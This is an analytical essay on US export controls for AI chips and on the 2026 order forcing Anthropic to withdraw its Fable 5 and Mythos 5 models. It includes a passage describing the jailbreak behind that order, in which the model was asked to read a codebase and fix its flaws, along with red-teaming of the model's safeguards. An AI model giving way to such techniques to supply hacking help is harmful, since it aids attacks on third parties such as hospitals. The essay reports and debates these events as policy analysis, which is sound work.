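Export controls let a government restrict whom a company sells to abroad, whereas purchasing power gives it influence only over products it wants to buy. Chips are the main target in AI because developers need tens of thousands of them and very few companies can make the best ones.

American export controls require a licence to send certain items to certain places or recipients, or for certain uses. They also apply to goods already abroad, such as a server that a company in Singapore resells to one in Shanghai. They cover the advanced AI chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because TSMC relies on American software and machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it change the rules without first asking for public comment.

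Export controls differ from other restrictions on trade with a rival. Under export controls, Nvidia needs a licence to send an advanced chip to the Chinese internet company Tencent. If the Treasury imposed full sanctions on Tencent, Americans could not do business with it at all, and banks would freeze its money in the United States. A tariff would tax the goods Tencent sold to Americans but let the trade continue. A limit on investment abroad would stop an American fund from buying shares in Tencent's AI business, even though no goods would cross a border.

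### How the rules catch a chip

BIS first considers a chip's performance. Its main measure, total processing performance, is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area.

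Licence requirements also depend on the destination and the buyer. Since November 2023, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo have needed a licence even for chips they install elsewhere. BIS reminded exporters of this in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Further rules apply to military users and to companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence.

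An export that needs a licence can still go ahead if BIS grants one. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant has an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the particular chip, buyer and use without presuming refusal. BIS can therefore relax a control a great deal by changing the review policy, while still requiring a licence for every sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the bureau reviews license applications for chip exports to buyers in China and Macau in January. It applies to chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

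| Chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Licence review for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limit of 21,000 is just above the score of AMD's MI325X. BIS seems to have based the limit on existing products, without identifying a level of performance at which a chip becomes dangerous.

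The easier review comes with conditions. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity that those customers need. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number delivered to users in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The cap seems to exclude chips designed only for China, since none are sold in the United States.

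### From the first controls to the H200

The Biden administration introduced the controls in October 2022. At first they restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made a version with slower data exchange and sold it to China as the H800. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 of these. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the data-exchange test. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, cited press reports that further updates were expected at least once a year. Nvidia then designed the H20 to score just under a lower processing-performance threshold of 2,400.

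In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with its "diffusion rule", which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a new control on some AI models (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). Close allies would have been largely exempt, while most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could import. Biden officials reportedly consulted Trump's team about the rule, but in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce it and promised a replacement. A year later BIS had not published one, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. Sales to data centres in countries such as Malaysia therefore escaped the planned limits, as long as the owner was not Chinese.

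Policy towards China changed direction several times. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. BIS issued its new review policy the following month.

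### A share of the sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the Trump administration 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and a similar AMD chip to China, in return for export licences. The deal was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging fees for licence applications. Nvidia told investors that month that the government had not issued a regulation to put the deal into effect.

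The share rose to 25% for the H200, and the administration collected it as an import tariff. The easier licence review covers only chips exported from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to import the chips into the United States before sending them to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that this route allowed the government to collect the tariff. It also served a security purpose, because an American laboratory could test the chips.

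Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from the H200 and related chips in China in its latest quarter. If the tariff applied to the full amount, the government received about $600 million. That is more than twice what the Bureau of Industry and Security spends in a year. But the federal government as a whole spends that much in about 45 minutes, so the money is unlikely to explain the policy.

Charging for licensed sales gives the government a financial reason to approve them. If it takes a quarter of the price, it loses that revenue whenever it refuses a sale, and officials who want to approve one have an argument unrelated to its danger. If the H200 would help the Chinese military, it would help just as much after Nvidia had paid. Washington has also pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their companies' sales of chipmaking machines to China, and those governments could ask why their companies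 should give up business that American ones may keep for a fee.

A defender of the tariff could reply that the public deserves a share when the government opens a valuable market, and that a higher price discourages some purchases. This is reasonable if officials collect the money only after deciding that a sale is safe, so whether the tariff is harmless depends on how independently BIS reviews the applications.

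### What the licence records show

Licence decisions are normally confidential. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a provision of the 2018 Act to publish the records for Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

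| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 9% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 5% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | about 608,000 | 69% |

The approved chips would fill almost nine data centres the size of xAI's initial installation in Memphis, which had 100,000 chips of the same generation as the H200. Under the 50% cap, American customers would have to receive at least 1.76 million chips of the same models before Nvidia and AMD could deliver all the approved chips.

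All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which Jamison (2026) reported in June in *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*. Unlike the Entity List, the Pentagon's list does not by itself stop Nvidia from selling to a company, and the Pentagon added some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Even so, former US official Chris McGuire found it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the chips and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also quotes Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who saw no sign that BIS approved every request, since it had allowed only about one chip in four.

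The approval rate is weak evidence either way, because companies that expect officials to reduce their request can ask for more. The details of the applications are more troubling. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion to unauthorised users as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications also named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Mast did not know whether BIS had approved any chips for them.

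*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the same day as the committee's records, summarised new allegations from The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Two of them said that he sometimes told staff to approve sales over the objections of other departments. Commenting on the published records, a BIS spokesperson said that licensing decisions involve consultation among several agencies, according to Inquisitr. This is compatible with the allegation, since officials can consult a department and then overrule it. Overruling a department isn't necessarily improper either, because the departments that review licences can appeal. The sources are anonymous, and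 the published records cover decisions but include little about the arguments behind them. Still, if the account is accurate, the review was not independent enough to resolve the worry about the tariff.

### Why few chips reached China

On July 14, seven months after Trump's announcement, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia said that US review and licensing took more than half a year.

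Beijing then became the main obstacle. Chinese companies needed government approval for each batch they imported. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the government let the first chips in only in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By then Chinese-made chips were taking over the market. In early November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong awaiting approval. Chinese officials had already discouraged purchases of the H20, and they seem to have treated the H200 similarly to protect the growth of domestic chipmakers.

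Sales increased in the autumn, and Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from these sales in the quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

Nvidia itself then stopped shipping its licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, announced the halt on November 17, five days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. His resignation followed reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. Nvidia's board set up a committee on national security and export controls on the day of the announcement. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national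 security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

The government had not publicly asked for the halt. Its licences remained in force, and three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Nvidia probably judged that a business Beijing could block at any time was not worth more trouble in Congress. No new rule required the halt, so Nvidia could reverse it. Huang was chief executive again by early December.

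### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use an American chip without importing it. For example, a company in Malaysia could buy 10,000 Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in Shanghai, whose engineers would connect over the internet. The chips would never enter China and the developer would never own them, so rules about shipping goods to China or to Chinese companies don't clearly apply. A bill to extend export controls to such remote access had passed the House but not the Senate.

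On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule without waiting for Congress. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, face additional licensing requirements. Tang reports that the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a date 90 days later. The difference may arise because the department's Bureau of Industry and Security often puts a rule into effect at once but gives companies more time to comply with parts of it.

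BIS said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the White House National Security Council. Regulators rarely say publicly that others wrote their rules. Bessent had complained days earlier about the Commerce Department's delay in restricting sales to Megaspeed, so the statement probably reflects a struggle over who controls the policy.

The rule covers an important gap, but renting out chips is in one way less risky than selling them. If the US government discovers that a rented data centre is serving the Chinese army, it can press the owner to cut off the customer, whereas it cannot recover chips that have been sold to China. Yet in 2026 it approved sales of hundreds of thousands of chips and then restricted remote access. The argument for restricting both is that remote access is hard to monitor, since a customer can hide behind a shell company and the owner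 of the data centre earns more by not checking who its customers are.

### The Entity List

The controls described so far depend mostly on a chip's performance and on where the buyer is based. The Entity List lets officials restrict a named organisation's access to far more than chips. Suppliers may need a licence to sell a listed company ordinary servers, software and laboratory equipment. They already need one to sell advanced chips to DeepSeek because it is Chinese. Listing DeepSeek would extend the requirement to other American technology and warn suppliers who might not know of its alleged military connections. Americans could still download its models, because the list restricts exports to a company, not imports from it.

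The Entity List quickly becomes less effective if officials don't update it, because buyers change their names and create new intermediaries. BIS added Tenco Technology Company in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons, then amended the entry twice as Tenco renamed itself. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that BIS added to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. BIS made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026.

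The freeze followed a trade truce. In September 2025 BIS had extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations, which affected an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan in October, the Commerce Department suspended the ownership rule for a year and paused other export control actions affecting China.

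A committee from several departments had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for listing in 2025, Reuters' sources said, but the Commerce Department never published the decisions. Some of the companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that crashed in Poland. Kessler wanted to avoid listing Chinese companies for fear of escalating tensions, the sources said. A government may have good reasons to trade a security measure for something else, such as continued supplies of Chinese rare earths. But while the listings are withheld, American suppliers have no warning about companies that officials have already judged dangerous.

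BIS resumed adding companies to the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that a rule filed on November 23 covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, and the others are linked to Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. None of the seven is in mainland China, and DeepSeek is not among them, so the listing is weak evidence of whether the truce still protects Chinese companies at home.

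The case also shows how long enforcement can take. American authorities opened their investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months later, after Huang's resignation had made the matter front-page news.

### The argument for selling

Huang has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". Supporters of sales argue that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps American chips ahead. They say Chinese developers who use American chips remain dependent on American technology, whereas a ban creates a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. They also say the United States can sell chips one generation behind the best without losing its lead.

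The claim about revenue is weak at present. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. AI companies elsewhere are short of computing power, so Nvidia can often sell the chips it doesn't sell to China to another customer. BIS accepted this logic when it made exporters certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. The claim would be much stronger in a slump, when Nvidia had unsold chips. Nvidia also has more than H200 sales at stake. Customers in China and Hong Kong provide about 9.5% of its total revenue, which presumably includes other products and chips for use abroad.

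The claim about dependence has better evidence. Nvidia's CUDA software, which programmers use to run AI on its chips, makes changing suppliers slow and expensive. The applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still want American hardware despite four years of controls. But Beijing decides whether they may have it, and in 2026 it mostly refused. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off supplies, and a buyer who expects a cutoff has a strong reason to find a Chinese supplier. China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, so steady sales from the beginning might not have prevented this.

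The risk from exporting older chips to China depends on how many it gets. A few thousand H200s would matter little to the balance between the United States and China, but several hundred thousand could support more than one frontier developer. By BIS's measure, 879,868 H200s would have as much processing power as about 390,000 B200s. The H200s would need more electricity and space and would be harder to connect, but China can build power stations and data centres quickly.

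### The argument for denial

Supporters of export controls argue that computing power largely determines how good a developer's models are, and that it is what China lacks most. They also argue that the United States and its allies can withhold chips because they control the supply, and that delaying China is worth the lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

More computing power makes AI models more capable, but not proportionally. If OpenAI's logarithmic rule holds, a developer with half as many chips as a rival trails it by a fixed amount rather than being half as capable. DeepSeek's success with about 2,000 H800s showed that good engineering can make up for some of the shortage. But American developers can copy efficient methods and apply them to far more chips.

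There is good evidence that China is short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. People would also be unlikely to pay smugglers, or rent servers through companies in Singapore, if Chinese factories could supply all the chips they needed. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

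Smuggling also weakens the claim that the United States can withhold chips. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) describes the company's defence as ignorance. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters, which could show what officials had told Nvidia. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asks why the government let Huang put profits ahead of national security. The committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on December 17 and has authorised a subpoena if he refuses.

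Export controls can work despite smuggling, because smuggled chips cost more, come without support from Nvidia and are hard to collect in large numbers. But the controls have rarely had a fair test. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until the rules changed in late 2023, and they could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. From October 2025, BIS added no one to the Entity List for at least eight months. Chinese progress under these conditions does not show that strict controls would fail, and supporters cannot claim that the actual controls kept China behind.

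The value of denying China American chips depends mostly on how soon China can make enough good chips itself. If it needs ten years, denial could preserve a large American advantage throughout the period when AI may matter most, but if it needs two, the United States would gain a short delay and permanently lose a market. American officials cannot observe China's progress directly, but they can infer something from Beijing's decisions. Beijing kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted, either because it expected domestic chips to be good enough soon or because those companies could rent what they needed in Southeast Asia. The November rule should help show which explanation is right. If Chinese developers lose their rented computing power and Beijing still refuses licensed chips from AMD, it is probably confident in its own industry. If Beijing starts letting them in, China's chip shortage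 is probably as serious as supporters of denial believe.

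## Export controls on AI models

Until 2026 the US government applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips, which have to be shipped abroad before a foreign company can install them. In June of that year the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. This raised the question of what it means to export a model that stays on the developer's own servers, since a developer can serve customers all over the world from a single data centre in Virginia.

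### Three ways to export a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers technology as well as goods, and technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company exports technology by sending it abroad, but the law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export.

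The Commerce Department can also use an is-informed letter to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a named activity. The requirement takes effect at once, but it can cover only exports and activities the law treats as exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

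| | Weights copied to a server abroad | A customer in London queries a model in Virginia | A foreign engineer works with the weights in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the recipient gets** | The whole model | The model's answers | The whole model |
| **Ordinary export?** | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| **Deemed export?** | No | No, because the customer is abroad | Yes, if the weights are controlled technology |
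| **Can an is-informed letter require a licence?** | Yes | Only if access is an export | Yes |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The diffusion rule, which was never enforced, would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Export controls generally do not cover weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download.

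Remote use is the hardest case and by far the most common. A customer in London types a question, a server in Virginia computes the answer, and only the answer is sent back. The Bureau of Industry and Security told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that this advice is still on the bureau's website.

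Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version that computers run. BIS doesn't treat handing over object code as a release, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Someone who can only send a model questions gets even less information about how it works.

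The government could reply that access gradually gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. It could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. A working program for breaking into a power company's network might qualify, and Just Security has pointed out that a foreign adversary who can get such a program from a website doesn't need the model's weights. The second argument seems stronger, though it would justify controls on attack code but not on ordinary answers such as a translated lease.

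In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that it doubted BIS already had that power. The bill is not conclusive evidence of this doubt, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

Deemed exports matter most for a developer's own staff. If an Indian engineer in California works directly with controlled weights, the law treats this as an export to India, unless the engineer is a lawful permanent resident of the United States. An engineer who only sends the model questions is in much the same legal position as the London customer, even if the engineer is in the same building as the servers. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could keep a developer's foreign researchers from fixing the flaws that worry the government, and would make such researchers harder to recruit.

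### The letter of June 12

In his June 2 order, President Trump invited developers to show the government their most powerful models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic then released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not tell at short notice which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to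 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows is-informed letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for concern about that risk, but knew of no precedent for using the regulation against every foreigner in every country.

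It is hard to see how a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence covers ordinary customers in Canada. The best argument for covering them is that a Russian officer could pose as a Canadian customer, but the officer could pose as an American just as easily, and the letter left Americans free to use both models. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later, which probably left a judge little to decide.

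The letter is legally compatible with the June 2 order, although it looks like a plain breach of the order's promise. In the text on the White House website, the disclaimer says only that the section on frontier models does not authorise a licensing requirement. Another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department claimed to be using one of them. The disclaimer therefore protected developers much less than they might have assumed.

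### What the government feared and what Anthropic replied

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher found it and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials. In the administration's account, given by David Sacks and summarised by Rozenshtein, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when it refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

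Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Its own staff, outside firms, the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities.

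The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic described what the jailbreak had produced so far, while officials presumably worried about what else it might get a model built on Mythos to do. A few trivial bugs are weak evidence of danger but could still show that a safeguard fails. Trying the same technique on harder targets and comparing the results with GPT-5.5's would have settled this. Officials may have done so, but they published nothing that would let anyone else judge.

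In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. He said BIS does not necessarily handle an is-informed letter the same way as a licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted the decision and said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. When a member asked whether BIS had done that assessment, he pointed to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

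Kessler may be right about the law, but it is odd that several departments review an application to sell one batch of chips when a single department can issue an order that removes a product from the world market. Under the June 2 order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, decides which models need special handling, but the Commerce Department did not need the Defense Department's formal agreement to act.

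### How the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, but Fable stayed offline. Mayer Brown quotes Anthropic's description of the partners as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". The new letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own from the licence requirement, which had formally applied to them for two weeks.

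On June 30 Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic said Fable would be back worldwide the next day. DW reported that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Those promises are vague, and the company would say it was already doing both. The more concrete change was a new safety filter, which the Commerce Department's AI centre tested, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the letter as ending the requirement for deemed exports too, but Lutnick did not give up his claim that he could impose such controls.

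OpenAI had meanwhile shown officials its next model, GPT-5.6. At their request, it released the model on June 26 only to approved organisations, about 20 by Steptoe's count. The list was not public, and other organisations had no way to apply. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad release, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

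### A framework that few people have read

Both companies said they wanted a repeatable process. The June 2 order gave officials until August 1 to design one, and on August 3 an official said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The same day, several Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, wrote to the administration asking for answers.

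Some of the framework's contents became public after officials met large technology companies on August 4. Developers may submit closed models for government review under security terms that both sides accept. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was astonished to get an answer so quickly but found it revealed very little. The two sides also agreed that month on producing records. In early November the Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless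 refused to release the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In Lawfare in October, Conner listed questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable before its release. A rule giving American officials first or exclusive access to models could end that arrangement without the British government ever seeing the framework's text.

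### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner had already argued in August, in the article for the Center for American Progress, that the reviews amount to licensing. The think tank leans left, but Dean Ball, who had worked for Trump, reached the same conclusion when Trump signed the June order. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A company is subject to licensing if it needs official permission to act and suffers for acting without it.
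2. The government now sets the standards for the most capable closed models and influences who may use them first and when everyone else may.
3. It can force a developer to withdraw a model within hours, as it did with Fable.
4. Developers know this and wait for approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.
5. The review is therefore a licensing system in practice, although no law requires developers to take part.

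The best evidence for the third step comes from Kessler. When a congressman asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". According to the law firm Spencer Fane, violating an export control order can also bring criminal penalties, so a developer could not realistically ignore the next letter.

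The evidence for the fourth step is weaker. The Fable order was closer to a product recall than to a licence, because Anthropic had already released the model and the government had tested it beforehand. GPT-5.6 is therefore the clearest case of a developer waiting for permission. OpenAI may have had other reasons to comply, such as its Pentagon contract or real concern about the model, but Altman's complaint suggests that it would have released GPT-5.6 at once if it had felt free to. A better test would be a developer that released a powerful closed model without offering it for review. If that developer faced no consequences, the claim that review is voluntary would be more credible.

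Even if the argument succeeds, the licensing it describes covers only a few American developers of closed models and leaves out published open-weight models. It also lacks the usual protections for applicants, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact.

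### When a model has serious hacking abilities

Many of these critics accept that the government needs some power to stop a release. Anthropic said so in a statement on the day of the order, and the Center for American Progress acknowledged that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* concedes that review before release is reasonable for models with advanced hacking abilities, since governments have long reviewed other dual-use technologies. According to an essay in Just Security, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, had suggested vetting models "just like an FDA drug".

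The case for such a power is that most of the harm from a misused model falls on people other than its developer, and that the harm is hard to undo. If a model helps criminals break into hospitals' computer systems, for example, the hospitals and their patients suffer most. A developer that holds back alone loses customers to those that don't, so even a careful company has a reason to release early. Withdrawing the model afterwards does little to help, because attackers keep any code it has already written for them.

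A delay helps mainly if defenders can use the time to find and repair flaws, and for that they need the model. The staged release of GPT-5.6 fits this reasoning fairly well, but the shutdown of Fable and Mythos fits it badly because hospitals and banks lost the models for two weeks along with everyone else. Critics quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

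The power also needs a standard that developers can meet. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and Reddie agrees that perfect security is unattainable for now. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the government could recall any model it chose. A more workable test would measure how much the model adds to what attackers can already do with other models. Fable would have passed that test easily by Anthropic's account but failed it by Sacks's, so someone independent would need to run it.

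### Proposed remedies

Publishing the criteria would be the quickest change, because it needs no new law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to release the framework. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use an existing holding category in its control list for technologies it has not yet classified. BIS would publish the technical features that concern it, and every developer whose model had them would face the same rule. The government has reason to keep some test questions secret, since attackers could learn from them and developers could train for them. It could still publish the list of abilities it tests, the deadlines and the names of the officials who decide.

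Judicial review would probably require legislation. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the law companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies in court, although companies can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Courts are also slow compared with the AI market. The Fable order lasted 18 days, and few judges would have decided a contested national security case in that time. A right to a quick hearing would therefore help companies more than a right to sue.

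The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had similarly proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) would add free speech safeguards to any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

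A statute could also give officials milder options than a shutdown. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has neither a standard way to evaluate models nor proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The government might, for example, have ordered Anthropic to disable Fable's computer security work for a week and leave the rest running. Kessler doubts that new rules would help and told the committee that more regulation does not equal more national security. But a clear procedure would also protect his bureau, which had to rely on a regulation about foreign spies because it had no law written for the purpose.

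### Who gained

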